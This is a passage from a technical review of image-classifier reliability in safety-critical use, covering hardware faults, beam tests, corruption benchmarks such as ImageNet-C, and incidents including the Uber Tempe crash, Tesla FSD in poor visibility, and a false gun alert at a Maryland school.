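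| Power supply | A voltage dip or a complete loss of power | The processor miscalculates or shuts down |

A transient fault does not damage the hardware. For example, a particle may flip one bit in memory, but the memory works normally again once the software writes the correct value back. A permanent fault, such as a broken circuit, remains after a restart. A timing fault delays a correct answer.

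Crashes are fairly easy to guard against. A watchdog timer can apply the brake if no new label arrives within, say, 0.3 seconds. If the brake needs power to stay open, a power cut also stops the crane. Neither safeguard helps against silent data corruption, where a faulty processor returns a wrong label on time, such as *empty* for a frame that shows a docker.

### Defects in the camera

Shrinking the frame by averaging its pixels hides small defects. When software reduces a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 224 by 224, each new pixel averages about 41 old ones, so a single dead pixel changes the new pixel by at most 2.4% of the brightness range. A dead column changes a whole line of new pixels by up to 12%. If the software keeps some of the original pixels and discards the rest instead of averaging, a dead pixel may disappear or survive at full strength.

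A cracked lens can distort a large area of an image. Andrea Ceccarelli and Francesco Secci built a software library that simulates camera failures, including dead pixels and broken lenses, and fed the resulting images to object detectors and a simulated self-driving car. A crane developer could use the same approach to test which defects the classifier tolerates, but it does not measure how often lenses crack on a quay.

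A frozen picture may be the most dangerous camera fault, because the image looks perfect. The network keeps labelling an old view of an empty quay, and the watchdog does not trip because new labels keep arriving. If the camera numbers each frame, the software can detect a freeze when the number stops rising. A checksum, a short code calculated from the frame's data, would also reveal most data corruption on the link.

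### What one wrong bit can do

The effect of a flipped bit depends on how the processor stores numbers. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit $s$, an eight-bit exponent $e$ and a fraction $m$, and its value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+m)$$

For 0.5, the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping its first bit gives 254, which changes the value to $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. A weight of that size can overwhelm everything else in the calculation. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 by only 0.00000006.

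An eight-bit integer weight has only 256 possible values, so flipping one bit moves it by at most 128 steps, or about 0.7 with the step of 0.0055 from the earlier compression example. Compressing the network this way can limit the damage from a flipped weight. However, many processors add up the products of eight-bit numbers in a wider format, where flipping one bit can do more harm.

### Injecting faults in software

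In software fault injection, researchers change a value while the network is running and compare its output with that of a fault-free run. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, did this in a simulation of an accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. They tested four image classifiers with six number formats. For each storage cell they examined in the arithmetic circuits, they made 3,000 runs, each with one fault.

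The number format strongly affected how often faults changed the label. In AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, 7.19% of faults did so with a 32-bit format that could represent values beyond two million. The share was 240 times smaller with a 32-bit format limited to values up to about 32. Most faults disappeared inside the network. In one test of AlexNet, about 84% never reached the last layer, because the network sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each small area.

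The smallest network was the most fragile. When faults occurred in the accelerator's main buffer, the label it assigned changed 70% of the time, compared with less than 0.2% for the three larger networks. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the network's small number of layers. A developer who chooses a small network for speed should therefore test how it responds to faults.

They also estimated failure rates and compared them with the ISO 26262 limit of ten failures per billion hours for the whole chip. Their figures for the accelerator's buffers add up to about 157 failures per billion hours for the smallest network and less than four for each of the others. At the highest rate, one crane working continuously would get a wrong label from such a fault about once in 730 years. A carmaker with a million cars, each on the road for an hour a day, would see about 57 wrong labels a year.

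### Tests in a particle beam

Cosmic rays produce neutrons that reach the ground and occasionally disturb a chip. In a beam test, researchers expose a running chip to a much stronger stream of neutrons or protons and count the errors.

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) tested two types of graphics processor while they classified images or located objects. Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. Turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to correct one wrong bit and detect two, reduced silent errors by only 14% to 22% on the older processor. It also increased crashes by up to 30%, because the system halts when it finds an error it cannot correct.

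Many silent errors are harmless because the network still gives the right answer. For YOLOv1, an object detector, the share of silent errors that changed the result rose from 8% without error correction to 61% with it. Error correction also reduced silent errors by 21%, which implies six times as many harmful errors with it as without it. There is no obvious way for error correction to cause such an increase, so the exact shares may be unreliable. The result is still consistent with many harmful errors starting in circuits outside the protected memory. For example, one fault in the circuit that schedules work can corrupt 32 parallel calculations.

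*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's chip for neural networks, exposed to a proton beam. Errors in main memory raised an alarm and halted the test, while most errors in the logic and on-chip memory raised no alarm.

In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested six vision transformers on a small chip that uses at most two watts. Their 266 hours of testing in a neutron beam correspond to about 29 million years of natural exposure. (The paper's figure of 258 billion years appears to be in hours.) The larger of two standard transformers had five times the error rate of the smaller one. Faults in the first step, which converts image patches into features, were the most likely to change the label, although later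 layers produced more errors overall. The model that used convolutions for the first step had the lowest error rate.

A silent error can also last for many frames. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a small classifier on an embedded board in a proton beam. In one block of 100 pictures, the classifier labelled the first 61 correctly and the next 39 *bird*, though none of the pictures showed a bird. The answers arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The observation ended only when the software reloaded the accelerator on schedule.

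At ten frames a second, 39 wrong classifications in a row would take 3.9 seconds, during which the crane would travel almost four metres. The software could catch such a fault by classifying a stored picture of a docker once a second and stopping the crane if the result was *empty*. This check could miss an error that affects a single frame, but the software normally has several frames in which to detect someone.

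The board also had one shorter run of wrong labels and seven interruptions, one of which ended only after the team switched the power off and on. All nine events happened under the wider of two beams, which also hit the main memory. That memory had no error correction, but Memon and colleagues do not conclude that it caused the events, because they used the wide beam last, when the board had already absorbed more radiation. The beam was far stronger than natural radiation on a quay, so the test does not show how often a crane would have such faults.

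### How well injected faults match natural ones

Injecting faults through software is inexpensive and lets researchers see where an error began, but it can change only the values that software can access. A radiation beam exposes the whole chip, but researchers can observe only the outcome. Simulating the circuits in detail would give more information, but Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours for one type of matrix multiplication.

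They compared fault injection with beam tests on YOLOv3, a later object detector. Injecting a mixture of four kinds of fault, some affecting 32 calculations at once, produced a share of harmful errors close to that in the beam. Single-bit flips alone produced a share 3.5 times lower than the mixture with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 times lower with 32-bit numbers. The close match may be partly due to the choice of pictures, because they injected faults only on pictures that had already led to harmful errors in the beam.

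This comparison casts doubt on failure rates from studies that flip single bits. Li and colleagues flipped single bits and left out control circuits and main memory, so their rates may be too low. Their comparison of number formats is more reliable because they injected the same kind of fault into every format.

### Processors with hidden defects

Faulty processor cores, as well as particles, can cause silent errors. In 2021, Google engineers reported finding a few processor cores per several thousand machines that sometimes miscalculated without any warning. Facebook engineers traced missing files to a core that calculated the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0 instead of 156 but got other calculations right.

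These were general-purpose processors in data centres, so the rate may differ for the chip on a crane. If one chip in a thousand had such a defect, a port with 20 cranes would have about a 2% chance of having at least one defective chip. A permanent defect is more worrying than a passing one because it can produce the same error every time the chip does a certain calculation. A single stored test picture might never trigger the defect, so the developer should use a varied set.

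### Memory errors caused on purpose

Attackers can also cause memory errors by accessing one part of a memory chip so often that it disturbs neighbouring cells. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that this works on a graphics processor. In the worst case, one wrong bit in one weight reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80% to less than 0.1%. Four other classifiers failed almost as completely, but errors in less significant bits had almost no effect.

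Error-correcting memory stopped this attack. *GPUBreach* (2026) used similar errors to gain control of the system, but with error correction switched off. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then got around the defence by causing errors in several bits at once, which error correction cannot always repair or even detect. All these attacks require the attacker to run programs on the same processor, so a crane with its own processor and no outside software is much less exposed than a classifier in a shared data centre.

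### Hardware standards, error correction and range checks

Bakhshi Germi would begin with a risk analysis and then choose components that meet safety standards. This is sound advice because the standards give engineers specific numbers, such as the limit of ten failures per billion hours in ISO 26262. But developers cannot tell from component data alone how many of a chip's faults would change the network's output from *person* to *empty*, so they still need injection or beam tests with the actual network.

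Error-correcting memory is worth having despite its limits. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, and it takes up about 6.5% of the memory. If the crane's network needs 80 milliseconds per frame, a 10% slowdown raises that to 88, which is still within the 100 milliseconds available. The developer has to choose it early, because some small boards do not support it.

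Range checks flag implausible values during the calculation. Li and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest values in each layer on test images, widened each range by 10%, and treated anything outside it as an error. The check caught 92.5% of the faults that changed a predicted label. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, it reduced the estimated failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 failures per billion hours.

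However, they left out the fragile small network and the two number formats with the narrowest ranges, because faults in them rarely produce extreme values. A range check would probably do less for a network with eight-bit weights. Chip makers can also strengthen the most sensitive storage cells, which by their estimate reduces errors in those circuits a hundredfold but increases cell area by 20% to 25%. A port that buys finished chips cannot do this.

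### Two chips with the same network

The crane could run the network on two chips and stop whenever their answers differ. A second two-watt chip adds little to the cost of a crane. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, consider duplication too expensive, which may be true for a powerful processor in a mass-produced car. Running the calculation twice on one chip is cheaper than adding a second and catches many temporary faults, but a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer both times.

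If each chip corrupts one answer in a million, independently of the other, both would corrupt the same frame only once in a trillion frames. But if the network has learned to label frames showing dockers in dark raincoats as *empty*, both chips will calculate the same wrong answer. If the network misses one docker in a thousand for this reason, so does the pair. A frozen camera that supplies both chips would also cause the same error in both.

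Protecting against learned errors requires a backup that works differently. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) suggests switching to a different network or, for greater robustness, a simple controller without AI. The paper also tests a monitor that checks whether a network's answers make sense over time, for example whether a nearby pedestrian suddenly vanishes. In a driving simulator, the monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. Those failures came from difficult scenes, not broken chips, but a processor stuck on *empty* would also make a docker suddenly vanish from the network's output.

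The monitor missed two cases in which the network mislabeled a pedestrian with high confidence, for example as *statue*. The crane's laser scanner could still stop the crane then if its signal goes straight to the brake controller. The scanner should also have its own power supply, because a voltage dip in a shared one could disturb the scanner and both chips at once.

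## Experiments with bad weather, poor light, blur and obstruction

Fog, darkness or mud can make the docker hard to see even when the camera has no defects, because they change the light before it reaches the sensor. This concern, the harsh environment, is the last on Bakhshi Germi's list.

### What bad conditions do to pixels

Fog scatters away part of the light from the scene and scatters other light into the lens. Pei, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?*, use a standard formula for the brightness $I$ of a pixel:

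$$I = tJ + (1-t)A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

$J$ is the brightness on a clear day, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, and $t$ is the share of light that gets through, which depends on the fog's density, $\beta$, and the distance, $d$. Suppose a docker's jacket has a brightness of 0.1 and the asphalt behind him 0.3. If half the light gets through from 20 metres away, the difference between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. At 40 metres it is 0.05, and at 100 metres it is 0.006, less than two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

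Images taken in low light are noisier because light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random. The count typically varies by 1% in a pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average, but by 10% in one that collects 100. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. A dock worker running at three metres per second covers 15 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. If he is 54 pixels tall in the image, the blur spans about five pixels, or a quarter of his width.

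Glare can drive a pixel to its maximum value, and the pixel then records nothing about the object there. Raindrops on the lens bend light and distort patches of the picture. Mud on the lens is out of focus and leaves a soft dark patch in the same place in every frame.

People can often recognize what is in such pictures when a network cannot. One reason is that many networks rely on texture, and blur removes fine detail, according to work by Geirhos and others cited in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Another reason is that people have seen fog and rain all their lives, while a network may have been trained only on clear pictures.

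### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the test that most later work follows. The test applies 15 artificial corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. The networks tested should not have been trained on these corruptions.

To compare corruptions of different difficulty, they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

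$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, and it is 100% for AlexNet. The last column below gives the range for ResNet-50, which had the lowest mCE of the seven standard networks in the comparison.

| Group | Corruptions | Corruption error, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | 80–83% |
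| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 75–89% |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 57–78% |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | 71–85% |

ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures but 77% as many on corrupted ones. Its advantage therefore came from better general accuracy, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in how well networks withstood the corruptions themselves.

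Model rankings still depend on whether they measure total errors or the accuracy lost to corruption. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applied 49 corruptions to pictures in question-answering tests for general vision-language models. Qwen models tended to make fewer errors in total, while InternVL3.5 models lost less of the accuracy they gained from seeing the picture. For a network that detects dock workers near a crane, total errors matter more, because a worker is in equal danger whether the network misses him because of fog or would have missed him in clear weather too.

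The average is less useful for the crane because JPEG compression counts as much as fog, and the 15 corruptions do not include rain, glare or mud on the lens. The developer should look at the results for each relevant corruption separately and weight them by how often that corruption occurs on the quay.

### Where scores stand, and the harder successors

Large pretrained networks have much lower error on ImageNet-C than earlier networks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error of 19.6 for Meta's DINOv3 image encoder, 22.7 for the encoder PE and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. But the DINOv3 model tested has seven billion weights, far too many to run on a two-watt chip on a crane.

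Other models perform much worse. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a CLIP model averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 37.0% in fog and 25.0% under motion blur. A method that adapts the model during use raised the average to only 26.3%.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, doubt that good ImageNet-C scores show that a network can handle unexpected conditions. Large collections of web images already contain blur, noise and bad weather, so a network trained on them has already seen similar corruptions. ImageNet-C̄, an earlier successor to ImageNet-C, has ten other corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC has twelve. The small transformers in *Later Is Better* (2026), which processed fewer image patches than usual to save time, averaged between 41% and 51% on these two benchmarks at the highest severity.

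For LAION-C, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that rarely occur even on the web. One replaces tiles of the picture with other pictures of similar colour, and another covers the picture with small stickers. They tested networks on 16 broad classes and asked 19 people to do the same task in a laboratory.

| | Average accuracy | Accuracy with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, the best network | 67.5% | 53.4% |
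| Best person | 55.2% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 29.1% |
| A version of ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 7.0% |

The best networks therefore match or beat people on strange pictures, while an older network small enough to run on a small processor is still far behind. The result with stickers is less reassuring than it looks, because at the highest level stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the networks probably used the visible background. Water in the background may suggest a boat, but a quay doesn't show whether a docker is hidden behind the mud.

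LAION-C is the better test of how a network handles unfamiliar distortions, but ImageNet-C is still more relevant to a port that expects fog. Training on foggy pictures is an advantage there if it helps the network recognise people in fog.

### Simulated and real haze

*Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018) compared artificial haze with real haze. It used the fog formula to add haze to photographs of 257 classes. It also collected photographs of 20 classes, including people and trucks, of which 4,610 had real haze and 3,000 were clear. The table gives the accuracy of VGGNet-16, an older convolutional network.

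| Training images | Simulated: clear | Simulated: heavy haze | Real: clear | Real: haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81.0% | 33.0% | 98.0% | 62.3% |
| Hazy | 72.9% | 67.8% | 88.7% | 81.2% |
| Both | 79.7% | 69.2% | 97.7% | 76.7% |

In both experiments, a network trained on clear pictures did much worse in haze, and training on hazy pictures helped. In the simulation, training on a mixture of haze levels worked slightly better in heavy haze than training on heavy haze alone, but with real photographs, adding clear pictures to the training data lowered accuracy in haze by 4.5 points. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated mixture contained every photograph at seven haze levels, which teaches the network that haze does not change the label, whereas the real clear and hazy photographs showed different scenes.

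Haze may not explain the whole drop from 98.0% to 62.3%, because the hazy photographs may also show smaller or more distant objects. A port can better isolate the effect of haze by using one fixed camera to film a dummy at the same marked distances on clear and foggy days.

### The reject option on distorted pictures

It would be safer for a network to give no answer when it cannot recognise an image. Bakhshi Germi tested his reject option, which runs a probabilistic network several times and applies a Z-test, on artificially distorted images as well as on held-out classes. As before, the values are partial areas, so a value below 0.5 does not mean that the method did worse than guessing.

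| Test | COCO: Z-test | COCO: softmax | CIFAR: Z-test | CIFAR: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld classes | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Motion blur | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Darkening | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Occlusion (part of the object hidden) | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The Z-test beat softmax on every distortion, by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.37 for withheld classes. Part of the difference may come from the task. The classifier is always wrong about a withheld class, but it may still label a darkened picture of a person correctly, so with distorted images the reject option has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

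The low values for darkening and occlusion are a serious weakness in a backup for bad conditions. If darkness hides a docker, the image looks like an empty quay. The network may label it *empty* in every run, and the Z-test cannot detect a consistent mistake.

### Cleaning the picture first

Bakhshi Germi's main remedy is to clean the picture before classifying it, which he considers effective only when the type of corruption is known. *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* tested cleaning with methods chosen for each known degradation. Its network scored 81.0% on undamaged pictures.

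| Degradation | No cleaning | Cleaned first | Trained on the same degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light haze | 74.6% | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Heavy haze | 33.0% | 43.0% | 67.8% |
| Mildest motion blur tested | 45.1% | 50.3% | 72.6% |
| Strongest motion blur | 11.2% | 12.0% | 59.0% |
| Mildest fish-eye distortion tested | 25.4% | 20.0% | 73.7% |

Cleaning the images helped with haze and blur, but much less than training did. With fish-eye lens distortion, cleaning made the network less accurate, even though the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the images.

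Pei and colleagues compared eight ways to remove haze from pictures. In the heaviest haze, the best of them raised AlexNet's accuracy from 21.7% to 42.5%, but training it on hazy pictures without any cleaning gave 51.9%. Cleaning both the training and the test pictures gave about the same accuracy as cleaning neither. Pei and colleagues also sorted cleaned pictures by eye into better and worse ones, and the network's accuracy on the two groups hardly differed.

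They explain that cleaning adds no new information. The fog formula supports this explanation. To recover the original brightness, software has to subtract the fog's own light and divide by $t$, the fraction of the scene's light that gets through. If that fraction is only 3%, dividing by it makes the camera's noise about 33 times as strong. The explanation is less convincing for restoration networks trained on many clear photographs, because they can add information about what scenes usually look like. But such a network might also replace a faint dock worker with plausible asphalt.

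These experiments used networks and cleaning methods from 2018 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of aerial photography, still found that how much cleaning helped an object detector trained on clear pictures depended on the method. The choice of method mattered much less once the detector had trained on cleaned pictures.

Software also has to recognise the problem before it can choose a filter. In *Restoring Without Forgetting* (2026), a restoration system identified the degradation correctly in 89.5% of 3,465 pictures. Darkness is common on a quay, and on one very small low-light set the system was right for only seven of 15 pictures. The restored pictures in that set had roughly 2.8 times the squared error that the right choice would have given.

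Cleaning pictures with a filter is most useful when a port buys a finished network that it cannot retrain. The developer should then test the filter and the network together, on clear pictures as well as bad ones.

### Training on degraded pictures

Training gives the larger gains, but mostly for the type and strength of degradation used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier studies in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. In the 2018 experiments, a network trained on the mildest motion blur scored 23.4% on the strongest, compared with 59.0% for one trained on the strongest. A mismatch in strength mattered less for haze, as the network trained on the heaviest haze still scored 72.9% on clear pictures.

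Since the developer cannot know the strength of the blur in advance, training on a mixture of levels is more practical. In the simulation, this mixture gave 61.3% accuracy on the strongest blur but lowered accuracy on clear pictures by 4.8 points. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes two broader approaches. One combines many kinds of alteration during training, and the other starts from a network pretrained on a very large dataset. A crane developer could use both and then add real pictures of the quay in rain, fog and darkness.

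### Other sensors in the same fog

A second sensor can supply information lost from the image. A laser scanner provides its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. Fog weakens the returning signal because the beam has to cross the fog twice. If a quarter of the light gets through in one direction, only a sixteenth completes the round trip.

The sensors also tend to fail together because they face the same weather. Suppose fog covers the quay 2% of the time. In clear air, the camera misses 1% of people and the laser misses 5%, while in fog each misses half. Overall, the camera misses about 2.0% and the laser 5.9%. Multiplying these figures gives 0.12% as the share of people both sensors miss, but the true share is 0.55%, nearly five times as high, even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather. The developer therefore has to test the pair in fog. Radar might be a better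 partner in fog, which weakens its longer waves much less than it weakens light, but metal containers produce strong radar reflections that can hide a person.

### A separate concern, or the same shift?

Under Abrecht and colleagues' definitions, fog is a triggering condition, and the safety concern is whatever makes the network fail in fog, such as a training set without foggy pictures. Ferreira and colleagues group weather and lighting with camera faults because both change the picture but not what it shows. They place pedestrians wearing unfamiliar winter clothes in a different group. Neither scheme has a separate entry for harsh environments.

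The 2018 experiments allow an estimate of how much of the problem comes from inadequate data. Heavy simulated haze lowered the network's score by 48.0 points, and training on that haze recovered nearly three-quarters of the loss. Training recovered about two-thirds of the loss from the strongest motion blur and just over half of the loss in real haze. The recovered shares can be attributed to inadequate data. The rest is a rough upper limit on the loss caused by information missing from the pictures, because a better network might have recovered more.

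A picture that looks unrecognizable may still contain enough information for a network to classify it. When Li and colleagues trained a network on their distortions, its accuracy on pictures redrawn as coarse vertical lines rose from 19% to 90% at the highest level of distortion. On the strongest mosaics, it reached only 48%. Some test pictures probably contain too little information for any network to classify, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because corruption at that level often hides the object.

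Bakhshi Germi's separate entry is justified for these cases, in which the crane has to detect that its camera's view is too poor and stop. It could measure visibility using a board with black and white stripes at the far end of the quay. If the stripes differ in brightness by 0.8 on a clear day and by 0.1 today, only an eighth of the light is getting through. The developer can use tests with dummies to set the level at which the crane stops. The board would not reveal mud on another part of the lens, but software could look for a patch of the image that stays the same while the crane moves.

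## Field studies and accident investigations

When a classifier rejects an image for poor quality, someone else has to handle the case, as nurses in Thailand found when their clinics began using Google's network for detecting diabetic eye disease.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and lead to blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take weeks to answer. Google's network was meant to give a result during the visit.

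Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed eleven clinics that used a deep network to assess photographs of patients' eyes, and interviewed the nurses (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). The network rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to assess. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs were dim. Slow internet connections also delayed the results.

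Rejecting a dim photograph is safer than guessing, but it can still leave disease untreated. If the network rejects a fifth of all photographs and each patient has one taken of each eye, between 20% and 36% of patients will have at least one rejected. The lower figure applies if a patient's two photographs are always rejected together, and the higher one if they are rejected independently. Patients with a rejected photograph have to see a specialist, possibly in another town, and some may not go. The network's error rate does not include disease that goes untreated for this reason.

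The network worked as built, so it did not malfunction. The poor light counts as a harsh environment on Bakhshi Germi's list, and the photographs probably also differed from those the developers had used. The rooms, connections and referral rules are part of the surrounding system.

Interviews are good for finding such problems, but they cannot show how often the network misses disease. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* measured this in 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The network missed 8.6% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked its work missed 15.2%. Because the specialists reread every image as a safeguard, the trial does not show what would happen if a clinic relied on the network alone.

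### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how the system had labelled her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
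| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The changes of label did more harm than any single wrong label because, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed. That left only one position, which is not enough to estimate speed and direction. The software assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a bicycle would follow its lane, but she was walking across the road.

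Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted the crossing, because it gave pedestrians a likely destination only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only if it kept tracking the person under the same label. None of Bakhshi Germi's eight concerns covers this gap in the specification. Uber had good reason to expect such crossings, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions.

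The crash is only indirect evidence about image classifiers, because the first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, a laser scanner. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, though investigators who visited the site at night found the street lighting sufficient to see someone crossing. The system reported no sensor failures. The NTSB's account does not trace the changing labels to the training data, so any link to the first three concerns is a guess.

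Uber's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. The NTSB concluded that not braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash had increased the risk.

The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Judging roughly from the recorded speeds, without the delay it would have hit her at about 18 if the hardest braking the software allowed had taken full effect immediately. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35. The failure to predict her path in the preceding four seconds therefore mattered more than the delay.

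Several other safeguards had failed or were missing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a later test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

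NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The company had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019). People are poor at watching for rare failures, and NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as the automation gets better. A port that relies on a crane operator as the backup for its classifier faces the same problem.

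Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It told the NTSB that, in simulation, the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is plausible, but Uber already knew how the crash happened and could design for it, so the simulation does not show how the software would handle a situation nobody planned for.

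### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and the software now relies on cameras alone. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into FSD after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 NHTSA had counted nine such crashes, one of them fatal.

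The suspected defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver, a kind of reject option. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) finds that in the crashes reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

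These findings fit the experiments in which haze and darkness reduced accuracy and weakened the reject option. The findings are still preliminary. NHTSA has raised concerns about a defect but has not established one.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has said publicly that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon counting", eliminates the effect of glare.

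NHTSA then moved to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*, the agency can consider forcing a recall if it finds a safety defect and Tesla does not issue one. In July it sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how many images of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the warning software's training, validation and test sets, and how many correct warnings, false warnings and misses the software produced. The answers could show whether the training data were inadequate or the tests too weak.

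NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of one driver warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It asks whether changes meant to reduce false braking made the software miss more real hazards, which is the same trade-off that Uber faced. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

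Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December, when an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site described it as under way (试驾备忘录, 2026, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*).

NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by cars using the same software. Most of these violations seem to happen at intersections. When a car runs a red light, the software may have misread the signal, or it may have read the signal correctly and planned badly.

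A fatal crash with driver-assistance software switched on is not necessarily caused by a classifier error. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three such crashes in federal filings. In another case, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system, by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

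### A false gun alert in Maryland

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert to search video from thousands of security cameras for guns. On 20 October 2025, the software raised an alert about a student outside Kenwood High School who had been eating crisps. Police drew their guns, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the empty crisp bag.

The classifier's error lasted about two minutes. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the sequence:

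| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert raises the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Safety staff review the picture and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives |

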